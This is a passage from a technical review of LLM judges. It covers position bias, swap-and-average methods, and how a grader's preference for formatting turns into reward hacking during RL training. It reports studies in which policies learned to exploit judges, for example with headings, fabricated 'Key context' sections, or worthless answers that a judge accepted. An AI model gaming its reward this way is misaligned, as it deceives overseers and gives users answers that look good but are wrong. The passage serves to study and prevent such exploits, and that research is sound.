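| Procedure | Calls | Share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed order, repeated | 10 | 8% |
| Three different orders | 3 | 70% |
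| Five different orders | 5 | 87% |
| Ten different orders | 10 | 100% |

Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, so a developer can shuffle the options three times and average the scores. Repeating the same order helps little because the position bias stays the same each time.

Averaging over orders often helps only a little. For Gemma-3-27B, the most biased judge, it raised the correlation with human ratings by 0.070 on stories and 0.027 on summaries. Clear improvements were mostly limited to strongly biased judges. The small gains are not very surprising, because a bias that adds the same amount to every response's score shifts the average without changing the correlation. Shuffling the criteria had similar results and clearly improved agreement in 6 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. The largest improvement was for GPT-OSS-20B on stories, from 0.201 to 0.290.

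*Autorubric* uses one random order per response instead of averaging several, so two equally good responses may get different grades because their lists had different orders. That could explain why scrambling hurt some of the judges in the earlier study. When Rao and Callison-Burch turned off *Autorubric*'s shuffling, accuracy fell by 0.4 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 4.3 for GPT-5.4 nano but rose by 4.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each configuration only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

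Changing the prompt helped less than averaging. Telling the judges to ignore the order left the spread of the line bonuses at 99% of its original size, and asking for step-by-step checks reduced it only to 92%. Writing the options as prose instead of a list increased it to 121%. The most effective prompt change was adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, which reduced the spread to 66%.

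More reasoning did not reliably help either. On the stories, GPT-OSS-20B's test statistic for position bias fell from 151 at low reasoning effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high. The researchers found no consistent improvement in agreement with people with more reasoning. They did not test the newest proprietary models, which may behave differently.

### One call or one call per criterion

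A developer can avoid the effect of criterion order by asking about each criterion in a separate call, because the judge then can't see its other scores. But the options within each call still have an order, even if they are only "met" and "not met". Gemma-3-27B's bias was stronger with two options than with five.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared the two methods on medical and scientific questions. Judging all criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. It also made a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, more likely to mark a criterion as met, especially near the beginning and middle of the rubric. Both methods used the same criteria, so this pattern can't be explained just by easier ones coming first. GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts changed much less.

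Stronger judges may gain little from scoring each criterion in a separate call. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a single call for all criteria and with separate calls, on nine sets of human-graded texts. Of the 27 comparisons, 16 showed the two methods within five points of each other in accuracy, and seven were inconclusive. In the other four, a single call was about six points more accurate for Luna and Gemini on essays by English learners, and about five points less accurate for Luna on long answers and for Gemini on assistant replies. The study did not vary the order of the criteria, so similar accuracy doesn't show that order had no effect.

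Using separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests, but cost only 1.82 times as much for Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini and 1.23 times for DeepSeek. Most of the cost is for the text the judge writes, and the judge writes a verdict and an explanation for every criterion either way. Providers also charge less for instructions that repeat from one request to the next.

The saving is smaller when each call repeats a lot of text. *MatrixReward* (2026) used a judge to compare pairs of responses on each criterion during training. Separate calls for each criterion used 2.00 billion tokens, nearly four times the 0.52 billion for single calls, because each separate call was almost as long as a single call. The models trained with separate calls averaged 63.02 on four benchmarks, compared with 62.23 for single calls.

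Averaging over several orders multiplies the cost of grading, whether the developer grades each criterion separately or the whole rubric in one call. For a rubric with seven criteria, trying three option orders takes 21 calls if each criterion is graded separately. Three whole-rubric calls could shuffle the criteria and the options together. With Luna, the 21 calls would cost roughly 2.3 times as much as the three, judging by Rao and Callison-Burch's figures for chemistry rubrics of about that length. The February 2026 researchers shuffled options and criteria only in separate experiments, so it is still unclear whether three joint shuffles are enough.

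## What happens when a format-sensitive grader is used as a reward

A grader's preference for formatting distorts the ranking when developers use the grader to compare models. When they use its grades as rewards, the preference also changes how the model writes.

### How a bonus becomes a habit

Many training methods sample several responses to one prompt and reinforce those that score better than the rest. In group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method of this kind, each response has an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

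advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a hard question, and all four are wrong. The judge rejects the three plain answers but marks the one with headings as correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433:

answer with headings: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

each plain answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

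Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −0.5. Either way, training makes the whole answer with headings more likely, including its false content. The reinforcement of headings adds up because they can appear in answers to thousands of questions, while the false content is specific to this one.

If one of the plain answers had been correct, the rewards would have been 1, 1, 0 and 0. The correct answer and the wrong answer with headings would both have had an advantage of +1. Without the undeserved reward, the wrong answer's advantage would have been −0.58. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes the same reversal when a rubric judge credits a response for content it doesn't contain.

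A bonus shared by all four answers cancels, because it raises every reward and the mean by the same amount. If the judge marks every answer correct, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. For one model in *OPD Before RL* (2026), a study of rubric-based training, all eight responses received full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups. But once most answers have headings, it is hard to train the policy to stop using them, because a plain answer that scores 0 beside three rewarded answers with headings has an advantage of −1.73.

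Even a tiny format preference can have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. The preference therefore matters most when the grader would otherwise score the answers almost equally, for example because they are all wrong.

An experiment with other flaws in LLM judges supports this. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model with judges that sometimes accepted worthless answers to mathematics problems, such as a lone bracket. The model learned to exploit the judge in 7 of 12 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 matching runs on easy ones. On the hard problems, where few other answers earned a reward, a worthless answer that the judge accepted had an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on the easy ones.

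Formatting is also easier to change than correctness. Training can only reinforce what the policy sometimes produces, and a model that doesn't know a fact may never produce the right answer. It needs no knowledge to add a heading. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a general version of this for training that rewards high scores but penalizes departures from the starting model. Under weak optimization, a trait becomes more common if it correlates with the reward among the starting model's own responses. For a trait that adds a constant bonus δ and is otherwise unrelated to the reward, this kind of training gives

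new odds of the trait = old odds × e^(βδ)

where β is the strength of the optimization. If a quarter of the responses have headings, the bonus is half a point and β is 4, the share with headings rises to 71%. If no response has headings, the share stays at zero.

Formatting can change quickly even when the reward has no flaw. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that most of the internal features that grew stronger as a model's reward rose responded to paragraph breaks, markdown and the divisions between reasoning steps. After training on one set of mathematics problems, the model's strict accuracy on another set rose by 13 points, but its lenient accuracy, which allows more variation in the form of the answer, rose by only 3. Most of what the model carried over to the second set was the answer format, which the strict measure legitimately required.

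### From biased data to a biased policy

Zhang and colleagues traced how a preference for formatting passes from training data to a reward model and then to a policy. They took a data set of 71,600 preference pairs and removed every example with the pattern under test. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen response had bold type or a list and the rejected response was the same text without it. The table gives the formatted version's win rate under each of the resulting reward models.

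| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The 0.7% that raised the win rate for lists from 51% to 77.5% was at most about 500 pairs, and about 100 pairs were enough to raise it to 71.5%. The effect was this strong partly because the added pairs were the reward model's only evidence about lists. In ordinary data, lists appear in both chosen and rejected responses, so the same number of biased pairs might have less influence.

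Zhang and colleagues also conclude that removing all examples of a pattern doesn't fully remove the bias. Without added pairs, the reward model's win rates are too close to 50% to establish this, but the policies trained with that reward model still increased their use of formatting.

They trained these policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a chosen response relative to a rejected one. Llama-3-8B-it wrote five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, a reward model ranked them, and DPO used the best and worst responses for each prompt. Bold type and lists became more common with all four reward models tested, including the one without added pairs.

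That reward model had almost no preference for lists when the content was the same, so something else probably explains the increase in lists. The reward model may have favored longer or more thorough responses, which often contain lists. A test with content-matched pairs can't detect this, so a grader can pass such a test and still make a policy use more lists.

In a second experiment, the researchers started with a model that rarely used bold type and a reward model trained to favor both patterns. They compared ordinary DPO, which uses only the starting model's responses, with two methods that keep scoring new responses. Iterative DPO collected new responses from the updated model in three rounds, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, did so throughout training. The last two columns show the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the score on GSM8K, a school math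 test.

| Model | Responses with bold | Responses with lists | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

The methods differed most on bold type. If 0.4% of the starting model's responses have bold type, fewer than 2% of prompts will have at least one such response among five, so ordinary DPO has few examples of it to train on. In iterative DPO and PPO, each increase in bold type gives the reward model more examples to reward. Lists were common from the start, and PPO increased them only slightly more than ordinary DPO did.

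The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 more than tripled under iterative DPO, while the GSM8K score rose by less than four points. These win rates come from a GPT-4 judge and are corrected for length but not formatting, so some of the gain may come from the policy's new style.

The table also can't show how much of the new formatting came from the added pairs. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues include two public models that other groups trained from the same starting model with larger preference data sets. One used bold type in 41.5% of its responses, and the other used lists in 57.4%. Formatting can evidently increase this much even when nobody deliberately biases the data.

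Best-of-n sampling had a smaller effect. It doesn't train the policy, but has it write n responses and returns the one with the highest reward. With the reward model that favored both patterns, the share of responses with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. If bold type alone had decided the choice, picking the better of two responses would have raised its share to 67%. The reward model chose the bold version in 83% of content-matched pairs, but when responses differed in content, other differences usually mattered more.

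### A policy that learned headings

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case that arose by accident. The experiment trained each of four models with each of four reward mixtures, for 16 runs. In 12 runs, some or all of the reward came from GPT-4o, which compared each answer to a question from the HotpotQA data set with a reference answer. An answer marked correct earned 1, and any other earned 0.

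In one unusual run, Qwen3-4B was trained only on HotpotQA and tested on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. It scored around 5% on SimpleQA for about 400 steps, then rose to about 95% within a few hundred more. In a separate evaluation of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the model's answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Su does not explain why the 31.3% is so much lower than the 95% on the training curve.

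The check for reference answers could miss a correct answer that is worded differently. That probably doesn't explain the gap, because before training, more of the same model's answers contained the reference (8.0%) than were marked correct (5.3%). Noise in the judge doesn't explain it either, because the share marked correct stayed between 32% and 34% across five repeated gradings.

The policy had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullets and bold type. On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses had headings and 55% had a section called "Key context", compared with at most 22% and 13% in the other runs. Su attributes the high scores to formatting, but also says the "Key context" sections were fabricated. Either the markup or the invented supporting text could therefore have raised the scores.

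To isolate the effect of formatting, Su had GPT-4o and GPT-5 add headings and bullets to existing responses without changing the underlying answers. GPT-4o then regraded them. The table shows the share marked correct for three versions of Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Questions | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
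| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| None | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Rewriting raised scores by 7 to 17 points for the models that hadn't learned the new style. Su concludes that GPT-4o favors structured answers and that the model trained only on HotpotQA gained little because its style already suited the judge.

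Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o and GPT-5 corrected or completed some answers as they rewrote them, just as GPT-4o corrected the spelling in Reber and colleagues' film reviews. Both can supply many facts that a model as small as Qwen3-4B can't. Su doesn't report how many rewritten answers contained the reference answer, which would have been a simple way to check this.

Two details in the table fit this explanation. First, GPT-5's rewrites raised the other models' scores more than GPT-4o's did, which we would expect if a more knowledgeable model added more correct content, though GPT-5 may also just format better. Second, GPT-4o's rewrites raised the SimpleQA score of the model trained only on HotpotQA by 10 points, almost as much as they raised the others' scores. If that model's style had already suited the judge perfectly, more formatting should have added little.

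The rewriting test therefore doesn't show how much GPT-4o's grades depend on formatting. A more informative test would use a script to delete the markup from the trained model's answers and then grade them again. If the scores stayed high, the more likely cause would be the invented context or the length.

GPT-4o accepted many answers that didn't contain the reference answer, and the policy learned to write such answers. This finding doesn't depend on the rewriting test, but it occurred in only one configuration, and the post doesn't mention a repeat of that run.

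Su later replaced the long judging prompt with a five-line one, set the temperature to zero and shortened the judge's reply, and has not seen the behavior since. This doesn't show which change helped, or whether any did. If the original setup produced the behavior in one run out of 12, the chance of not seeing it by luck would fall below 5% only after 35 runs. Su reports "many more" runs but doesn't give a number.

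### Cases from rubric-based training

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased rubric judges to observe a policy learning to exploit the bias. In their formatting test, a response earned an extra 0.5 points if it had a particular three-part structure. Qwen3-4B began to exploit this bonus at about step 301 when trained on instruction-following prompts, but never did when trained on health questions.

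The policy also adopted the structure slowly, probably because it was hard to write. The share of high-scoring responses that used it took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1 point. Even when directly prompted to write the structure, Qwen3-4B succeeded in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other rewarded habits, such as praising its own answer. Ordinary bullets are much easier to write, so a policy would probably adopt them faster.

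The policy also learned less about the task when trained with the bonus. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, it scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without the bonus, and 27.3 after training with it.

Formatting is harder to separate from content in ordinary rubric-based training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in its rubrics rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Training raised the share of these criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about avoiding errors and other faults fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports nearly the same pattern, with a rise of 15.0 points and a fall of 3.2.

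On medical questions, a panel of three strong judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Without the rubric, they rated the trained model higher for completeness but lower for accuracy, relevance and especially conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that a policy can satisfy style criteria with long, heavily formatted responses. However, they did not test formatting separately, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

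### What a test before training can predict

A test before training can reveal what a reward encourages. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculated their rubric rewards. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same size of change as a harmless paraphrase caused. The policy trained on this reward wrote answers four times as long, and its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The test matched the outcome well, but the researchers had chosen edits that imitate what trained policies do. Testers who haven't seen the trained policy have to guess which edits to try.

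Predicting what a policy will exploit requires knowing how often it already produces each kind of worthless answer, as well as the size of the grader's bias. Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the starting policy produced each kind by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of their main runs where the policy exploited the judge, it first exploited the kind with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first kind exploited in only 6 of those runs.

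A moderate bias toward common formatting can be more dangerous than a strong bias toward something rare. If 20% of a policy's answers are wrong but have headings, and the judge accepts 30% of those, then 6% of all answers receive an undeserved reward. A strange phrase that appears in 1% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time leads to undeserved rewards for only 0.9%. However, GRPO would reinforce the headings only if the judge accepted answers with them more often than it accepted the policy's answers on average.

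Lyu and colleagues tested one small policy and 14 known kinds of worthless answer. These answers were so rare that the researchers had to fine-tune the policy to produce them. Headings and lists are already common in many models' answers, so a tester can measure their frequency directly. But the prediction covers only the first exploit. In six runs, the policy later began to exploit another kind of answer, which the judge accepted more often than the first.

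The main limitation of testing a grader before training is that the policy will later produce kinds of responses that weren't available for the test. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this problem for reward models, which learn from the starting model's responses and become less reliable as the policy moves away from them. Su's case shows the same limitation for an LLM judge. A test of GPT-4o might have found a preference for headings, but it would have given the same result for all 12 runs that used this judge, only one of which went wrong. The test would also probably not have included responses with invented "Key context" sections.

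Developers therefore need to repeat the test on the policy's new responses during training and compare the rewards with a measure that the policy isn't trained on. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the reward rose throughout training, but the policy's score on a separate health benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

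## Judging in both orders: what it fixes, what it costs and where it fails

The usual defense against position bias is to judge each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. The developer then has to combine two results that may disagree.

### Two ways to combine the results

Swap-and-tie needs only the judge's verdicts:

```
1. Ask the judge to compare A and B with A shown first.
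2. Ask again with B shown first.
3. If the same answer wins both times, record it as the winner.
4. Otherwise, record a tie.
```

Swap-and-average uses scores or probabilities:

```
1. Get the judge's probability that A is better with A shown first.
2. Get its probability that A is better with B shown first.
3. Record the average of the two.
```

Grading prompts usually label answers by position, so "Assistant A" refers to a different answer in the second call, and the software has to match the verdict to the right answer. If it doesn't, a perfectly consistent judge will seem to switch its preference on every pair.

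A developer can also average plain verdicts by counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Two opposite verdicts give 0.5, the same as a tie. The two methods differ when the judge picks A in one order and declares a tie in the other. *LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025), a method for scoring student essays, records a tie in this case. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether judges favor related models, averages the two verdicts and records 0.75 for A. The choice matters for judges that often switch between a tie and a win, as Qwen3-32B did in *PRIMEAPE*.

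### A worked example

A simple model shows what each method does with a biased judge. Let x be the quality advantage of the first answer over the second, and let

P(first answer wins) = σ(γx + β)

The sensitivity γ measures how strongly the judge's preference responds to a real difference in quality. The position effect β is positive if the judge favors the first slot and negative if it favors the second.

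Suppose one answer is slightly better, so that γx is 0.5 when it comes first and −0.5 when it comes second, and suppose β = 1. The better answer then wins this often:

shown first: σ(0.5 + 1) ≈ 81.8%

shown second: 1 − σ(−0.5 + 1) ≈ 37.8%

average: 59.8%

A judge with the same sensitivity and no position effect would choose the better answer 62.2% of the time. A developer who always showed that answer second would conclude that it was worse. Averaging the results from both orders ranks it higher again, but with a smaller lead than it should have.

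Under swap-and-tie, if the two verdicts are independent, the better answer wins about 31% of such pairs and the worse one 11%, and the other 58% end in ties. Among the decided pairs, the better answer wins 73%. That figure doesn't depend on β, which cancels from the odds of two matching verdicts:

odds = e^(γx + β) × e^(γx − β) = e^(2γx)

In this model, position bias leaves fewer pairs decided but doesn't make the decisions less accurate. Even an unbiased judge would leave 47% of these pairs tied, because two independent verdicts would often disagree by chance.

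Real verdicts are rarely independent. At low temperature, most judges nearly always repeat their verdict on the same input, so much of the variation modeled as chance may be a stable opinion about a particular pair. If all of it were stable opinion, 44% of the pairs would end in ties (81.8% minus 37.8%), and an unbiased judge would produce no ties.

### Averaging shrinks real differences

The gap between 59.8% and 62.2% is an example of a general result. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, a method for ranking models from the verdicts of several judges, proved that averaging over both orders makes a biased judge look less sensitive to quality than it is. Their proof starts from the averaged probability that an answer with quality advantage x wins:

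m(x) = ½ [σ(γx + β) + σ(γx − β)]

For two equally good answers, x = 0. Since σ(−β) = 1 − σ(β), the average over the two orders is exactly one half, so the preference for a slot cancels out.

The next step is to find how quickly m(x) rises with quality. The derivative of σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which has the same value at β and −β. The slope at x = 0 is therefore

m′(0) = γ σ(β)(1 − σ(β))

Sensitivity is a slope in log-odds, which change four times as fast as the probability when the probability is near one half. The averaged judge's sensitivity is therefore 4γσ(β)(1 − σ(β)).

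Now let D be the judge's position bias between equally good answers:

D = σ(β) − σ(−β) = 2σ(β) − 1 = tanh(β/2)

Then σ(β) = (1 + D)/2 and 1 − σ(β) = (1 − D)/2, which gives

averaged sensitivity = γ(1 − D²)

In the worked example, D is 0.46 and the factor is 0.79. For a judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and the factor is 0.36. Position largely determines this judge's verdict in either order, so a small difference in quality has little effect on it.

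The averaged probability still rises with an answer's quality, so the better answer still scores higher. But the measured gap between two systems is too small, and a developer needs more comparisons to detect it. This shrinkage can also mislead a developer who combines several judges and drops the least sensitive, since a judge may rank low only because of strong position bias. On one data set, Mixtral-8x7B moved from 19th to 15th of 20 judges in sensitivity once Liu and colleagues accounted for position.

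They tested the formula on 18 judges and 990 questions. They used 594 questions to estimate each judge's position effect and the scores of the compared models, and 198 others to estimate each judge's sensitivity with and without the position effect. For the 15 judges with a usable ratio, leaving out the position effect reduced the estimated sensitivity almost exactly as predicted, with a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios. Llama-4-Scout's estimated sensitivity, for example, was 0.36 without the position effect and 0.67 with it.

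That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both sensitivities are calculated from the same verdicts. If the quality gaps are small and the orders balanced, the two calculations give a ratio close to 1 − D² whether or not the judge behaves as the model assumes. Stronger evidence is that adding a position effect reduced the log loss of predicted verdicts on unseen questions by 14% to 23% across four data sets.

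When Liu and colleagues averaged the two orders, the median judge kept 93% of its position-adjusted sensitivity, but Llama-4-Scout kept only 54% and gemma-3n-E4B 71%.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was the extreme case, choosing the first answer in more than 99% of its verdicts on pairs it saw in both orders. Its D was therefore above 0.98, so averaging leaves less than 4% of its sensitivity. When sensitivity was estimated without a position effect, it ranked 17th of the 18 judges. Liu and colleagues warn that a low rank alone doesn't prove a judge unreliable, but this judge's estimated sensitivity in the held-out test was zero even with the position effect included. Its verdicts contained almost no trace of a preference for a correction to recover.

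The remedy in *OSCAR* is to estimate position along with everything else:

P(first answer wins) = σ(γₖ(s_first − s_second) + βₖ)

Here, s is a system's score, and each judge k has its own sensitivity and position effect. The full method adds terms for length and for answers from the judge's own model family. It doesn't require judging every pair in both orders, but the developer must record which answer came first as well as which one won.

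On MT-Bench, the fit without position ranked claude-v1 first of six models, while the fit with position ranked GPT-4 first, as human voters did. This comparison doesn't show that swap-and-average would have chosen the wrong winner, because the first fit ignored position. Including position improved predictions of individual human votes only slightly, lowering log loss from 0.569 to 0.560.

### Averaging log-odds instead

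The shrinkage comes from averaging probabilities. In the worked example, the log-odds in favor of the better answer are 1.5 when it comes first and −0.5 when it comes second. Their average is 0.5, which converts back to 62.2%, exactly the unbiased judge's figure. In general, the position effect cancels:

½ [(γx + β) + (γx − β)] = γx

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, prove the same for lists of any length. If position adds a fixed amount to each option's score, the effect cancels out when you average the log-probabilities of the option labels over a set of orders that puts every option in every place once. Their software reads these probabilities from the model instead of having it write a reply.

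This method needs the probabilities behind the verdict, which some providers don't supply. It probably also works less well for judges that reason in writing first, because the final letter mostly repeats the conclusion of that reasoning. Position effects also aren't always a fixed amount. On two tasks with 20 options, reversing the list changed about 33% of the answers, averaged over 11 models. After averaging over 20 orders, reversal still changed 14% on one task and 18% on the other, although it should change none if the effect is a fixed amount.

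### What happens to the ties

Swap-and-tie picks a winner for few pairs when the judge has a strong position bias. Awuni and colleagues collected 9,312 verdicts from judges in four open-weight model families, showing them every pair in both orders. The two orders produced different winners on 55.4% of pairs. The rate was 42.1% for Qwen 2.5 and 78.8% for Gemma 2, so swap-and-tie could pick a winner for at most about 21% of Gemma 2's pairs.

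Random variation alone can't explain a rate like Gemma's. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p in either order, independently each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If it instead picks the first slot with probability q regardless of the answers' content, they differ with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%. Gemma's rate corresponds to a q of about 0.88. Rates below 50%, such as those of Qwen and Llama, could come from random variation or a milder position bias.

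Whether the ties help or hurt depends on how the developer scores them. Soumik compared single verdicts with swap-and-tie on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially appealing one. The table shows the share of results that matched the label and how often each judge's result on MT-Bench was a tie.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, swap-and-tie | Ties on MT-Bench | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, swap-and-tie |
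|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 3% → 14% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 24% → 33% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 4% → 21% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 4% → 17% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 4% → 13% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

Judging in both orders raised agreement on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 points and lowered it on LLMBar by 1.5 to 11.1 points. On MT-Bench, 24% of the human labels were ties, but four of the five judges declared ties on only 3% or 4% of pairs, so the extra ties from judging in both orders could turn wrong answers into right ones. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after Soumik corrected for the number of comparisons in the study.

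LLMBar has no ties among its labels, so every recorded tie counts as an error. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 62% of pairs, wrong in both on 16%, and reverses itself on 22%. One of the two verdicts on each reversed pair is right, so a single verdict is right on 73% of pairs on average (62% plus half of 22%). Swap-and-tie records every reversed pair as a tie and is right on only 62%. These figures are close to GPT-4o's actual ones, so ordinary reversals could account for GPT-4o's entire loss of accuracy under swap-and-tie.

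If the developer leaves out the ties in the same example, accuracy is about 80% on the pairs the judge decides, which are 78% of the total, compared with 73% for a single verdict. Counting each tie as half a success brings accuracy over all pairs back to 73%. The losses on LLMBar therefore come mostly from the scoring rule and don't mean that swapping made the decided verdicts worse.

Other evidence suggests that reversed verdicts contain little information. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small open judges on JudgeBench. The first verdict was right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where the judge kept its choice after a swap, but on only 47% to 51% of those where it didn't. A developer collecting labels to train a reward model would lose little by discarding the second group. A benchmark that requires a winner needs another rule, such as comparing the averaged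 probabilities or asking a stronger judge.

Soumik got higher agreement by combining swap-and-tie with a prompt that asks for rubric scores and step-by-step reasoning. On MT-Bench, agreement reached 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 69.5% for both Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Soumik attributes the gain to the prompt making verdicts more consistent across orders. The main evidence is that Claude's ties fell from 33% to 12%.

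The tie rates don't support that explanation. In a single order, Claude declared ties on 24% of pairs with the simple prompt, compared with 4% when it had to reason step by step. Swapping the order added eight or nine percentage points to the tie rate in either case, so Claude seems to have declared fewer ties without contradicting itself less. None of the other four judges had fewer ties with the combined prompt than with swapping alone.

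### Formatting moves with the answer

Swapping can't remove a preference for markdown, because the markdown is part of the answer and moves with it. Let φ be the bonus that a judge gives to the formatted answer. That answer's chance of winning is

shown first: σ(γx + φ + β)

shown second: σ(γx + φ − β)

Swapping the order reverses the position effect but not the format bonus. The bonus changes both verdicts exactly as extra quality would, so you can't separate the two by combining the verdicts. If the answers are equally good and the format bonus φ and position effect β are both 1, the formatted answer wins 88.1% of the time when shown first and 50% when shown second. That averages 69%, compared with 50% for a fair judge.

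Swap-and-tie can even make the preference for formatting look stronger. If the verdicts in this example are independent, half the pairs end in ties, and the formatted answer wins 88% of the rest. Each of those wins holds in both orders, so a developer might trust it more than a single verdict.

In Soumik's tests, swapping the answer order changed the bias score for markdown by at most 0.06, while the scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. With 50 questions, a change that small could be due to chance.

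Awuni and colleagues found that swapping also fails to remove judges' preference for models from their own family. Even after they averaged both orders, judges supported models from their own family 6.7 points more than judges from other families did. Among pairs that got the same verdict in both orders, the difference was 21.1 points. Awuni and colleagues don't treat the larger figure as a corrected estimate, because stable judges such as Qwen supply more of those pairs.

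### The cost of extra orders

Judging in both orders takes two calls per pair. Comparing ten systems with one another on 500 questions produces 22,500 pairs, which take 45,000 calls. At Soumik's estimated prices for the combined method, those calls would cost about $22 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $340 with Claude Sonnet 4. The expense matters more in training, where the judge compares new responses at every step. Judging every pair in a group of eight responses takes 56 calls in both orders, instead of 28 in a single order.

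Judging each pair again in the reverse order doesn't always improve the result much. Shibata and Miyamura had five models compare pairs of student essays and converted the verdicts into scores. The table shows how well those scores agree with human ratings on TOEFL11, a set of essays by English learners. The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

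| Judge | Verdicts that changed after a swap | Agreement, one order | Agreement, swap-and-tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 51.4% | 0.510 | 0.536 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.0% | 0.588 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 0.628 | 0.633 |
| GPT-4o | 17.0% | 0.648 | 0.645 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.5% | 0.664 | 0.658 |

With swap-and-tie, the two judges that changed their verdicts most often gained about 0.02 or 0.03, and the two most stable gained nothing. On a second set of essays, no judge gained more than 0.009. The researchers drew the pairs in random order, so position errors could partly cancel across thousands of comparisons even without swapping. Swap-and-tie also doubled the number of calls. In a separate test with GPT-4o, agreement rose with the number of pairs, so spending the extra calls on new pairs might have helped as much.

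Longer lists need more calls. A judge that ranks five answers in one call could see them in 120 orders. Moving the first answer to the end after each call puts every answer in every position once, but this still takes five calls. These rotations also keep most neighboring answers together, so they don't cancel any effect one answer has on the score of the next.

In *AnyJev*, Zhang and colleagues used fewer rotations by stopping once the leading option was far enough ahead in log-probability. With Qwen2.5-7B, this took an average of 10.6 of 18 rotations on one task and 9.0 of 20 on another. They could show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of decisions would differ from those based on all the rotations. They couldn't meet that standard in two of the four combinations of model and task. The tasks involved sorting short texts into categories, so the savings may differ for grading long answers.

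### Random order

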